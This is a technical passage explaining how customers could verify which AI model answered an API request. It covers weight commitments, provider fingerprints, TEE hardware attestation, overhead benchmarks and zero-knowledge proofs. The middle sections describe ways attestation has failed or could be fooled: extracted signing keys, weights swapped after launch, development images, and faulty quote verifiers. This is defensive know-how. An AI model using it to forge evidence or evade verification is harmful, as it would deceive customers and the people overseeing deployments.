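The developer publishes C and keeps the salt secret. An auditor who later receives the salt, the weights and the configuration can recompute C to check whether they are what the developer committed to.

Song proposes a more elaborate commitment of this sort, called model_id, that later proofs can use without revealing the weights. It covers the weights exactly as deployed, including their number formats, so a quantized copy would need its own model_id. Updates to the model_id are public, so outsiders would learn that the provider had changed something, but not what it was.

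A public log of such commitments would expose a silent update only if each answer also came with evidence of the weights that produced it, from trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof. Suppose a developer logs C₁ in June and switches to a quantized copy in August without telling anyone. The log still contains only C₁, and signed receipts would not help, because the developer could keep writing C₁ on them. If evidence were required with each answer, it would either fail to match C₁ or be missing.

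Even without such evidence, the log prevents the developer from changing its account later, for example by claiming in September that the August weights were the June weights all along. Investigators who gain access to the servers can compare the weights they find there with the log entry. The log also gives a fixed definition of the model, which anyone alleging a substitution needs.

### Dated names and system fingerprints

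Today's APIs identify models by name, with no published hash for customers to compare the name with. Many names include a date, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613. Developers may switch an undated name to a newer version, but they intend a dated name to keep referring to the same version.

OpenAI's API also has a field called system_fingerprint. The API specification, in a change titled *add system_fingerprint to chat completion chunks*, says the field represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with". OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI* page, part of an open standard for monitoring software, gives the example fp_44709d6fcb. xAI's *Fingerprint* documentation says that every response from its API includes such a value.

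The field helps developers who want repeatable answers. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns in its API reference that using the same random seed does not guarantee the same result, and tells developers to check the fingerprint for changes in the backend. But the software developer Schmalbach notes that a new value does not show what changed, and the provider does not list the components behind it. Customers cannot recompute it either. Sometimes the field is empty. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*, includes a response from February 2024 with the dated model name but no fingerprint.

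The serving program vLLM does disclose how it builds its fingerprint. According to its documentation page *fingerprint*, the default value combines the software version, the way the model is split across processors, and the first eight characters of a hash of the configuration. That hash covers the model's identity and quantization settings, among other things. The operator can replace the fingerprint with any text or leave it out, so a host could run a 4-bit copy and return the fingerprint of the 16-bit original. The program computes the fingerprint when the server starts and then reuses it, so it would not change if someone swapped in different weights later.

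The default is still useful when the host is honest. If half of the host's servers started with the wrong quantization setting, their fingerprints would differ from the rest, and a customer who saved the fingerprint with each answer could see which answers came from those servers.

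## How can trusted hardware attest to the model that answered?

A vLLM fingerprint is only as trustworthy as the server's operator. An attestation is harder to fake because the chip signs it with a key that the operator can't read.

A server for large models needs this protection on both the ordinary processor, which runs the serving program, and the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. On the processor, the program runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the host machine cannot read it. Intel's version of this technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's data-center GPUs since the H100 have a confidential computing mode that blocks other software from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts data traveling between the two chips.

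Some AI chips don't support confidential computing. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a workaround in which only the confidential virtual machine may use the chip. The data still reaches the chip unencrypted, and the paper calls the approach "not airtight".

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer wants to put a question to an open-weight model on a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how the two chips prove what they are. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open-source prototype of a confidential inference service, adds the exchange with the customer. Together, the steps are:

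1. Nvidia builds a private signing key into every GPU at the factory, where no software can read it. Intel issues certificates for the keys of its own processors.
2. The host starts the confidential virtual machine. During startup, the system measures the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the command line that holds the startup settings.
3. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted connection. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns it in a signed report on its own firmware and state. The software checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia, that Nvidia has not revoked them, and that the measurements match those Nvidia publishes for that version.
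4. The serving program checks the weights, loads them and generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the virtual machine.
5. The customer's software, called the client, sends a fresh random number as a challenge. The virtual machine hashes the challenge together with its public key and asks the processor for a report that contains this hash. A protected Intel program signs the report, and Intel calls the result a quote.
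6. The client checks the signature, confirms that nobody has switched on debugging, compares the measurements with published reference values, and recomputes the hash from its own challenge and the public key.
7. If everything matches, the client and the virtual machine use their keys to agree on a shared secret. The client encrypts the question with it, and the virtual machine encrypts the answer.

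The system stores the measurements in step 2 as a single hash, v, so they take up very little space. Each time the server loads an item, v becomes H(v, H(item)). If an operator loads a modified kernel, v changes, and nothing the server loads afterwards can change it back.

The comparison in step 6 is only as trustworthy as the reference values. A provider could write a dishonest serving program, publish its measurement, and pass every check. Somebody outside the company therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same measurement. This requires a reproducible build, which turns the same source into an identical file every time. According to *OpenPcc*, nobody has yet managed this for a complete virtual machine at production scale.

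### Tying the answer to the machine

A report about a machine doesn't show where an answer came from. The provider could attest an honest server and send the customer's question to another one. The hash in step 5 prevents this:

d = H(challenge, public key)

The processor signs d as part of the quote, so the quote is tied to one particular public key. Only the attested virtual machine holds the matching private key, so a different server could not decrypt the question, and the client would reject any answer encrypted with the wrong secret. Cai and colleagues built a test endpoint that worked in a similar way. It displayed the measurement alongside a hash of the public key for its encrypted web connection, so that users could check both.

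For attestation to show which model answered, the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the virtual machine. In many web services it ends earlier, at a machine that decrypts incoming traffic and distributes it among the servers. The provider can then send the question to any server, so the attestation is no longer evidence about the answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for both arrangements, because a developer may want to protect only its weights.

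The shared secret can convince only the customer. A court or a newspaper would have no reason to believe them, because they could have used the secret to encrypt a made-up answer. The virtual machine could solve this by signing a receipt like the one a provider could sign itself, but with a key that belongs to the measured program. To put the wrong weights on the receipt, the provider would have to break the hardware or change the program, which would change its measurement. The customer would need to keep the quote with the receipt, since the quote connects the signing key to the program. The *OpenPcc* design uses only the encrypted session.

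### Getting the weights into the measurement

Most of this sequence would be the same whichever model the server ran. The GPU's report covers its firmware and state, so an H100 returns the same measurements for an 8-billion-parameter model as for a 70-billion one. The serving program usually reads the weights from a disk after startup, so a provider could change the model and keep the same firmware. The *OpenPcc* client, for instance, checks a digest of the virtual machine's firmware, but the paper describes no measurement of the weights.

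Cai and colleagues describe a chain of checks that reaches the model's weights. The hardware measures the kernel, the command line and a small startup program. The startup program checks the disk that holds the rest of the software, including the serving program. The serving program then hashes the model's files and checks that a given model name always has the same hash. To skip this last check, a provider would have to alter the serving program, which would change the disk's hash. In the test endpoint, the expected disk hash was on the command line, so changing that expected hash would also have changed the hardware's measurement.

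The host controls the disk, so if the program hashes a file and then reads it again to load it, the host could swap the file in between. To prevent this, the program must either copy the data into protected memory before hashing it or check each piece as it reads it.

Linux's built-in dm-verity feature can tie a model's weights to the startup measurement through a hash tree over the whole disk volume. The provider puts the weights on a read-only volume, divides the volume into small blocks and builds a tree of hashes over them. The root of the tree goes on the kernel command line, which is measured at startup. When a program reads a block, the kernel checks it against the tree and does not return it if it doesn't match. Tinfoil's Modelwrap is one design that includes a hash of the weight volume in the measurement.

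A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes 140 GB, or about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. A block can hold 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so four levels of hashes connect any block of the model to the root hash. The server can start without first hashing all 140 GB.

The root identifies the bits on the disk, but not how the serving program uses them. Some serving programs can convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits while loading them, or add a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior. In both cases the attested hash would still be correct, but the customer would get a different model. The settings that control these features, the hidden prompt and the sampling rule must all be in the measured software or on the command line. The measurement does not cover any of these that the operator can change while the server is running.

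The operator also has to stay out of the virtual machine after startup. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run their servers, can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. Nothing the administrator does there changes the startup measurements. Their system therefore measures each application separately and gives it secrets only if it passes. The *OpenPcc* design instead removes every login from the image.

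### Weights that nobody outside may see

Anyone can compute the hash that an open-weight model should have, but for a closed model, the customer has to compare the attested hash with a commitment that the developer published earlier.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system that provides most of what is needed to attest to a model, although they designed it to keep prompts secret from the companies that handle them and weights secret from the cloud company that owns the machines. The protected program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. The developer stores its weights encrypted, and a separate key server holds the key. When the loader starts, it sends the key server an attestation with a temporary public key. The key server checks that this is the approved loader and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only that loader can read it. The loader then decrypts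 the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

This lets the developer confirm that a trustworthy machine is getting the weights, but it doesn't show the customer which weights the machine got. According to the paper, one loader can run many different models, which is convenient for the developer but means that the loader's measurement is the same for all of them.

A small addition would fix this. After decrypting the weights, the loader could compute their root hash and include it in the value that the processor signs:

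d = H(challenge, public key, weights root)

The client would then check that the root matches the developer's commitment. The loader should hash the decrypted weights, because re-encrypting the same model with a new key would change the hash of the encrypted files.

The loader's code has to be open to inspection, or the developer could write a loader that reports the committed hash whatever model it loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the cloud company could share the source code with each other or publish it. Sharing it would be enough for those two companies but would leave out the customers, who have the most reason to doubt the developer's claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that whoever builds the program could add something that is not in the source. They recommend reproducible builds, so that the other parties can build the program themselves and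 check that the results match.

With an open loader and a published commitment, a customer can verify that today's answer came from the same secret weights as last month's. Cai and colleagues consider this enough for a closed model, because its name is only an alias for particular weights. The customer still can't tell whether the weights are good or whether they are the ones tested before release.

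### OpenPcc as a working example

The *OpenPcc* prototype runs Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. Apple and Google already run confidential inference services, but both use their own chips. *OpenPcc* criticizes this arrangement because the same company operates the service and vouches for the hardware. The prototype uses hardware anyone can buy, so Intel and Nvidia vouch for the machine and the provider only operates it.

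The server collects a quote from the processor and a report from the GPU, and sends both to Intel's attestation service. The service checks them and signs a single token that covers both chips. A gateway between the customer and the server stores the token and passes it to clients. The gateway also forwards the encrypted questions and answers, but does not have the key to decrypt them.

Storing the token saves a lot of time. Getting a new one takes about 2.03 seconds, while the client's own checks take 1.53 milliseconds. If N requests share a token, the cost per request is

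2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds

or about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000. However, the random number in the token comes from Intel's service and not from the client, so the customer learns that the machine passed the check within the last few minutes, not that it passed just now. A token lasts five minutes.

The prototype took a median of 6.73% longer to produce the first token of an answer than the same service with its hardware protection switched off, and it generated the remaining tokens 3.78% more slowly. The delay was worst for a single short prompt, at 28.9%, because the GPU had so little work to do that the fixed overhead made up a larger share of the total time.

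The prototype still lacks much of what a service would need to prove which model it runs. Besides leaving out the weights, it starts from an ordinary Debian Linux image that outsiders cannot rebuild bit for bit. Its client accepts processors that Intel lists as out of date, which could include machines with known security flaws. It also handles only one GPU, and the largest models need many.

### What the protection costs

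Early measurements suggested that confidential computing added little overhead. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Phala Network, a confidential computing company, reported an overhead below 7% for most typical requests. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput (tokens produced per second) on H100s, and the loss shrank as the server handled more requests at once.

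Later results vary much more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an H100 rented from Google Cloud. They work at Anonym, a Mozilla company, so their tests are independent of the chip makers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 for Confidential.ai. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in low figures, has published its own for the B300, another chip in the Blackwell generation.

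| Source | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost | Extra time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama-3 8B | 15.38% with 1 request, 2.88% with 64 at once | 9.23% with 1 request, 16.18% with 64 |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15% | 21.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3 30B | 17% | 27.8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1 8B | 35.0–62.8% | 11.2–38.3% |
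| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 229B | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight | Not in the headline result |
| Nvidia (vendor) | B300 system | Qwen3.5 397B | 1.0–7.5% | Not published |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which differ from the table's figures because they divide by the slower, confidential result and the table divides by the normal one. They found that the larger model reached its limit earlier in confidential mode, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. They advise companies to plan for 15 to 25% more capacity. They ran their tests with Secure Boot, a startup protection, switched off.

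The software explains much of the variation. Asad and Grunseid found that each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. The extra time for one generation step is therefore roughly

number of submissions × 12 microseconds

A test with vLLM made about 185 submissions per step, which would add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Bundling many submissions into one removes most of this delay. The delay also matters less on a busy server, because it stays about the same while each step produces tokens for many users.

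Another test used SGLang, a serving program like vLLM. On the standard version, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39% of its throughput because confidential mode forced the program to wait while it copied each new token back from the GPU. With a patch that moved the copying to a separate worker, a 72-billion-parameter model lost a median of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

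When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead too. The overhead was small for long answers but reached 14.4% on eight GPUs when answers were only 256 tokens long. Loading a model also takes longer, because data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. At that rate, a 140 GB model would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. This delay hardly matters for a server that runs one model for weeks, but it would matter for a provider that keeps switching models to follow demand.

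A large provider with well-tuned software and many users could realistically lose only a few percent of its capacity. A small host that switches on confidential mode without changing anything else could lose a third. Asad and Grunseid did not include attestation or startup in their measurements, but Schambach and colleagues timed an attestation at about 1.2 seconds. They left out some verification steps because their hardware was a pre-production model. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, but a service that gives every customer a fresh challenge would do it more often.

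### What a successful check proves

If a provider measures everything described above and a customer's client accepts the quote, the customer can conclude that the answer came from a virtual machine that started with the measured software and settings, and that this software loaded weights with the published hash. This conclusion depends on three conditions, each of which can fail in practice: the chips keep their keys secret, they isolate the virtual machine, and the published code contains no hidden way around the checks.

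Unlike the result of an outside test, this conclusion applies to a single answer. A provider could not avoid detection by sending only 1% of requests to a cheaper model, because the client checks the server's identity before every session and would refuse to send those requests.

The guarantee does not cover the provider's scheduler, which decides where each request goes. If a provider publishes reference values for 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model and the client accepts either, the scheduler can send customers to the 8-bit version at busy times and every check will still pass. The client has to accept only one version, or at least record which one answered.

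A gateway that forwards encrypted messages can't read or change them, but it can delay or drop them. Unless the server rejects repeats, the gateway might also submit the same encrypted question twice and return the shorter answer, judging by message size. A gateway that does more than forward messages, such as shortening long conversations or screening requests with a classifier, needs to read them, so it has to run in its own attested machine.

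Billing usually happens outside the measured program as well. The program can count the tokens it generates, but unless it signs the count, the customer has only the number on the invoice. Customers who use the provider's website have a more basic problem, because the provider also supplies the code that checks the quote. They need a client from someone else, or one whose source others have inspected.

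In August 2025, a bug routed Claude requests to servers meant for longer inputs. If those servers had their own measured configuration, a client that expected the usual one would have refused to connect, and Anthropic would have noticed the error quickly. Attestation would not have caught another bug that month, a compiler fault that dropped the most probable token, because the servers were running exactly the software Anthropic intended.

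## Where does hardware attestation fail?

Attestation can show which model answered only if the chip's key is still secret, the server has not changed since the hardware measured it, and somebody has competently checked the measured software. Each condition has failed since 2025, either in research or on commercial servers. Some of the failures mainly exposed customers' prompts, but others would have let a provider or an intruder answer with a different model while every signature stayed valid.

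### A signing key outside its chip

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers that use Intel's TDX or similar protections. An attacker with physical access to a running server could use it to recover cryptographic keys, according to Phala (2025), a company that rents out confidential virtual machines and sells access to models running in them.

An attestation can't be trusted if its signing key has leaked. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. Anyone with the key can sign any measurement on any computer. A provider with the key could run a 4-bit copy of a model on unprotected machines and send customers attestations for the 16-bit original. The customers' software would accept them, even though the model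 was not the one claimed and the promised privacy protection was missing.

Intel and AMD treat attacks that require physical access as out of scope for these protections. The protections still defend against hackers and remote administrators, but they don't help much when the customer distrusts the company that owns the building. A chip maker can revoke a key once it learns of a leak, but a provider that had extracted its own key would not tell the chip maker.

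Phala said its cloud customers remained protected, and concluded that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs. Its Proof of Cloud scheme is meant to tie attested machines to known data centers. This is useful when a provider rents its servers, because the provider's staff can't open them without the cloud company's help. If the provider owns its data centers, the scheme would only confirm that the machine is somewhere the provider's own staff can reach. Customers would then depend on outside inspectors and locked cabinets as well as the chip.

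Stealing a key takes deliberate fraud, though. Attestation could still catch accidents, such as misrouted requests, at a provider that hadn't stolen one.

### Measured at launch, changed later

A server may answer questions for weeks after its startup measurement. Suppose it starts on November 1 and an intruder takes control of it on November 6. A customer who sends a fresh challenge on November 7 gets a fresh signature, which proves that the machine is running now. But the signed measurements still describe the server as it was on November 1, because the intruder's program doesn't have to add itself to the running hash of what the server has loaded.

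An intrusion of this kind happened at NEAR AI, which sells access to models running in TEEs. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that an outsider exploited a flaw in SGLang, its serving program, to run code on an inference server. On November 8, the intruder could have watched the server process customers' requests, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data from 18 AI agents, which ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from vulnerabilities in the software inside the TEE.

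*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traced the flaw to an administrative function for updating the model's weights on a running server. NEAR AI had never set a password for this function. A bug in the company's proxy, the program that receives requests from outside, let the attacker reach such administrative functions between November 6 and 8.

Even without the flaw, an operator could use a function like this to load other weights after launch without changing the startup measurement. NEAR AI reported stolen data but no change of model. Still, as long as an outsider could run code on that server, its attestation quotes could not prove which model was answering.

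A provider could remove the function from the measured software, or change it to add the hash of the new weights to the running hash before loading them. Either change would stop an operator from swapping models through the normal controls, but not an intruder who already runs code inside the server, because that code could load weights without using the function.

### Servers left in development mode

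Phala's sales page for one of its models, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, offered attestation and signed receipts. According to Phala's account, as summarized in ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, an attacker compromised a server handling requests for this model on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8. The attacker also obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. The breach involved a setting that should not have been on a production server.

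Miller reports that the server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker still needed a way in and found one through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar problems, with Phala's production traffic passing through software left in development mode.

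The attestations themselves had contained another warning. *Is private inference real yet?*, Miller's comparison of providers, records that on May 5, 2026, every model under Phala's own label started from a development image that let the operator log in remotely. This may not be the setting that mattered in October. The login was part of a measured startup script, so anyone who read the script could see it. A client could have refused to connect but could not have disabled the remote login.

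The reported harm from the October breach was to privacy and credentials. The remote login seen in May also undermined the claim about which model was running, because an operator who can log in after startup can change what the server runs. Nothing suggests that Phala did so, but its customers had bought evidence so that they wouldn't have to trust Phala not to.

An incident at Phala in June shows a different weakness. The company's cloud service did not properly check who was allowed to change a virtual machine's settings. Phala later explained that an attacker had replaced the startup scripts on other customers' machines with one that copied their secrets when the machines restarted. Phala says the attestation chain was not affected. Since its software measures the startup script, the restarted machines should have reported a different measurement. A key service that compared this measurement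 with an approved value could have withheld the secrets. The same comparison would not have revealed a problem at NEAR AI.

### Checking the checker

Attestation can also fail because the software that checks the quote is faulty. *PT-2026-4820* (Positive Technologies, January 2026) lists a flaw in dcap-qvl, a library for verifying Intel quotes, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The library is supposed to confirm that a genuine Intel program signed the quote. It downloaded a description of that program but didn't verify the description's signature, so a forged description could make a fake program look genuine. An attacker could therefore have given customers using the faulty version false evidence about the model without stealing a key or touching a server.

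Phala fixed this and other faults after a researcher reported them. It also began requiring several checks that it had previously left to each user's policy. Leaving them optional was risky because a customer who didn't know about a check would probably never switch it on.

NEAR AI has added Intel's attestation service to its inference, so the company running the workload no longer checks it. NEAR AI also keeps the raw evidence available for customers to check themselves. This makes it harder for an operator to misreport a failed check. It would not have prevented the November intrusion, because the server had started with the software NEAR AI intended, and the flaw was in that software.

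Test results can be misleading too. The confidential computing company OPAQUE has published a standard for releasing encrypted weights only to approved hardware. It says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The kit's 91 tests all pass, but Help Net Security notes that they run on made-up evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works, but a company still has to test the machine it plans to use.

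### One professional audit

Matching a program to its source code is useful only if somebody has read the code. NEAR AI and Phala both build on dstack, open-source software for running applications in confidential virtual machines. Venice, a company that resells access to such servers, also relies on dstack indirectly for its encrypted service. Miller found that dstack had had only one professional audit, and that no private inference provider he knew of offered rewards for reporting flaws in it.

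Two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity audited dstack between May 26 and June 13, 2025, examining its libraries, command-line tools and system images. Phala quickly fixed the problems they found. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* also covered the differences between development and production images and whether the software records measurements at the right moment. Both questions later proved relevant. However, an audit of dstack can't ensure that a company deploys the production image, and it doesn't cover the password settings of a separate program such as SGLang.

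Broader audits are possible. In early 2026, ExpressVPN hired the German security firm Cure53 (2026) to test its enclave-based service ExpressAI. The audit covered the client, back end, cryptography, key handling and underlying infrastructure. Any audit is out of date once the provider changes its software or settings, so a provider that updates often needs continuous review.

Volunteers and small companies have done most of that review. One of them, teemoon, makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July 2026, dozens in all. It noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those functions and the outside world. It did not notice that one of the functions could run code or that the proxy had a bug. On its incident page, which Miller quotes, teemoon concedes that the audits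 "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain".

Reviewers did worse with Venice, whose servers pass encrypted prompts to attested machines. Each request includes the key with which the machine should encrypt its answer, but that key is outside the encrypted part of the message, in a section that Venice's server rewrites every time. A researcher who goes by KTibow reported in November that an insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed this.

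The flaw KTibow described as a threat to privacy also weakens the evidence that the attested model wrote the answer. Anyone who knows a customer's public key can encrypt text with it, so someone who intercepted the answer could presumably replace it. The customer could detect the replacement if the attested machine signed its answers and the client checked the signatures. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the conversation. The attested model might then still write the answer, but in response to an altered prompt.

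### Does openness make up for it?

Supporters of attested services can reply that outsiders could find these faults because the code was open and the providers published their attestations. NEAR AI notes in its incident report that the code, dependencies and settings of its confidential service remain public. An ordinary API gives outsiders nothing comparable to inspect. If a conventional host had left an administrative function without a password, customers would probably never have heard about it.

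The record supports part of this reply. Outsiders spotted Phala's development images, NEAR AI's missing password and Venice's misplaced key. Miller could also use NEAR AI's published settings afterwards to work out what had gone wrong.

But finding a fault did not get it fixed in time. Phala's development images were spotted more than five months before the October breach, and NEAR AI's password was still missing about three months after teemoon flagged the problem. Intruders can read the same public code and settings as the volunteers.

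Outside testing, not attestation, exposed the breach at Phala. Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent AI hosts about two million prompts, each containing a unique link or password, and watched for anyone using those links or passwords. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that attackers had been stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. This kind of test works on any host without its cooperation. It can reveal that someone read a prompt, but not which model answered it.

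OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many hosts, then removed three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name them, and later accounts disagree about two of the three. Both ENTER.CO and Miller include Phala, whose traffic from OpenRouter stopped after November 11. Miller notes that TEE-based hosts are overrepresented among the three, since they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. With only three cases, that could easily be chance, and it doesn't show that attested hosts are less secure than others.

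Outside reviews would protect customers better if the client software acted on them. Miller's comparison describes one such arrangement for NEAR AI, which records changes to its software settings on a public blockchain. When the settings change, a client called hermes will not connect until someone has reviewed and approved the new version. This prevents silent updates, but a reviewer can still miss a security flaw and approve the version. teemoon had read NEAR AI's vulnerable image without seeing how an attacker could get in.

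## Can a provider prove the whole computation cryptographically?

A cryptographic proof does not rely on a key hidden in a chip or on the server's administrator, so a stolen signing key or an intruder on the machine could not make another model's answer pass the check. Researchers have now built such proofs for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But proving an answer takes dozens of times as much computation as producing it, and the proof covers an integer version of the model, which providers do not normally run.

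### Turning an answer into equations

The provider, called the prover, starts from public information: the model's architecture, the request, the answer and a commitment to the weights. It claims to know weights that match the commitment and that turn this request into this answer. To prove this:

1. The provider commits to the weights once, when it releases the model.
2. It defines the model as an exact function on whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding step.
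3. It runs this function on the request and records every intermediate number.
4. It commits to the record and proves that the numbers satisfy the equations of every layer, that each layer starts from the previous layer's output, and that the last layer leads to the tokens in the answer.

The equations use a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. If p is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19. Wrapping creates a loophole, because an equation can hold in the field even when it is false for ordinary numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. To close the loophole, it also proves limits on the size of the numbers, so that both sides of every equation stay below p.

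### Checking a product with a random vector

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests a claimed product without repeating the multiplication. Take these two matrices and their product, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

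Suppose a cheating prover claims that the last entry is 51. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and multiplies it by B and then by A:

Br = (28, 38), A(Br) = (104, 236)

Multiplying the claimed product by r gives (104, 239). The second numbers differ, so the verifier rejects the claim. With the true product, both calculations give (104, 236).

Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². If n is 4,096, the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

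A wrong product can pass by chance. The vector (2, 0) would have missed the error because it multiplies the wrong entry by zero. Once the verifier has chosen all but one entry of r, only one value of the remaining entry can make the errors in a row cancel, so a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/p, or about one in 2.1 billion with Solberg's prime.

The prover must not know r before it makes its claim. If it knew that r would be (2, 3), it could add 3 to one entry of a row and subtract 2 from the next, and the errors would cancel. In a live exchange, the verifier sends r after the claim. For a proof that anyone can check later, the prover computes r by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't choose r.

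### From one product to a whole model

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices. An API customer does not have a closed model's weights, and the record of a run, which Solberg puts at several terabytes for 16,384 tokens, is too big to send. The sumcheck protocol solves this by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single random point. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, who published it in 1992.

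The last entry in the example is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Number the two terms k = 0 and k = 1. The line a(k) = 3 + k passes through 3 and 4, and b(k) = 6 + 2k passes through 6 and 8. The entry is then g(0) + g(1), where

g(k) = (3 + k)(6 + 2k) = 18 + 12k + 2k²

An honest prover sends this polynomial. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50 and picks a random point, say k = 5, where the polynomial equals 128. To check that value, the verifier needs only a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16, whose product is also 128.

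To claim 51 instead, a prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13k + 2k². This passes the first test, since 18 + 33 = 51, but at k = 5 it gives 133 instead of 128. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so checking at a random point from a large field will almost certainly expose the false claim.

For a longer sum, the prover numbers the terms in binary and uses one variable for each binary digit. Each round replaces one variable with a random number, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a model was trained, gives the chance of accepting a false claim as at most

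μn / |F|

where n is the number of rounds, μ is the highest degree of the polynomials and |F| is the size of the field. With 12 rounds, quadratics and a field of 2.1 billion elements, the limit is about one in 89 million. A full proof contains a huge number of such rounds, so Solberg draws the random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

According to *zkLLMPoT*, sumcheck "reduces the size of a claim; it never discharges one". In the example, the verifier still needs trustworthy values for a(5) and b(5). If B contains weights, the prover opens its commitment at that point and shows that 16 is consistent with the committed weights. If A contains the previous layer's output, the value 8 becomes a new claim about that layer, which another sumcheck reduces. In Solberg's system, the claims move backward this way from the answer to the request, which the verifier already knows.

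### Hiding the weights

Knowing that b(5) = 16 reveals something about the weights. A verifier who also learned that b(2) = 10 could work out the whole line, and so the secret entries 6 and 8. Real proofs reveal such values too. Sable has no protection against this, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal all of a model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models.

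A zero-knowledge proof prevents the leak by mixing random numbers into the commitments and messages without invalidating the checks. FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, protects the weights this way, but according to Solberg, one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

### Why softmax costs more

A finite field offers only addition and multiplication, which suits matrix products but not softmax. In an attention layer, the model gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the current one. Softmax turns the scores s into positive shares that add up to 1:

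share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

Exponentials have no simple equation in a finite field, so provers use a public table that lists the output for every permitted input, and show that each input-output pair in the computation appears in the table. They do the same for other nonlinear functions and use similar checks for rounding.

An argument called LogUp checks many lookups at once. Suppose a table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the computation used 4 twice and 9 once. The prover states these counts, and the verifier tests the following equation at a random Z:

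1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

If the computation had used a 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), which no set of counts on the right could match. The counts wrap around as well, so p copies of the same forged value would add up to zero and disappear. A proof for 16,384 tokens needs about 720 billion lookups, far more than p, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰ (about a billion).

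Exponentials and rounding are a small part of the arithmetic on an ordinary server, but they account for much of the work in a proof. Sumcheck handles a whole matrix product together, while each softmax share needs its own committed number and lookup.

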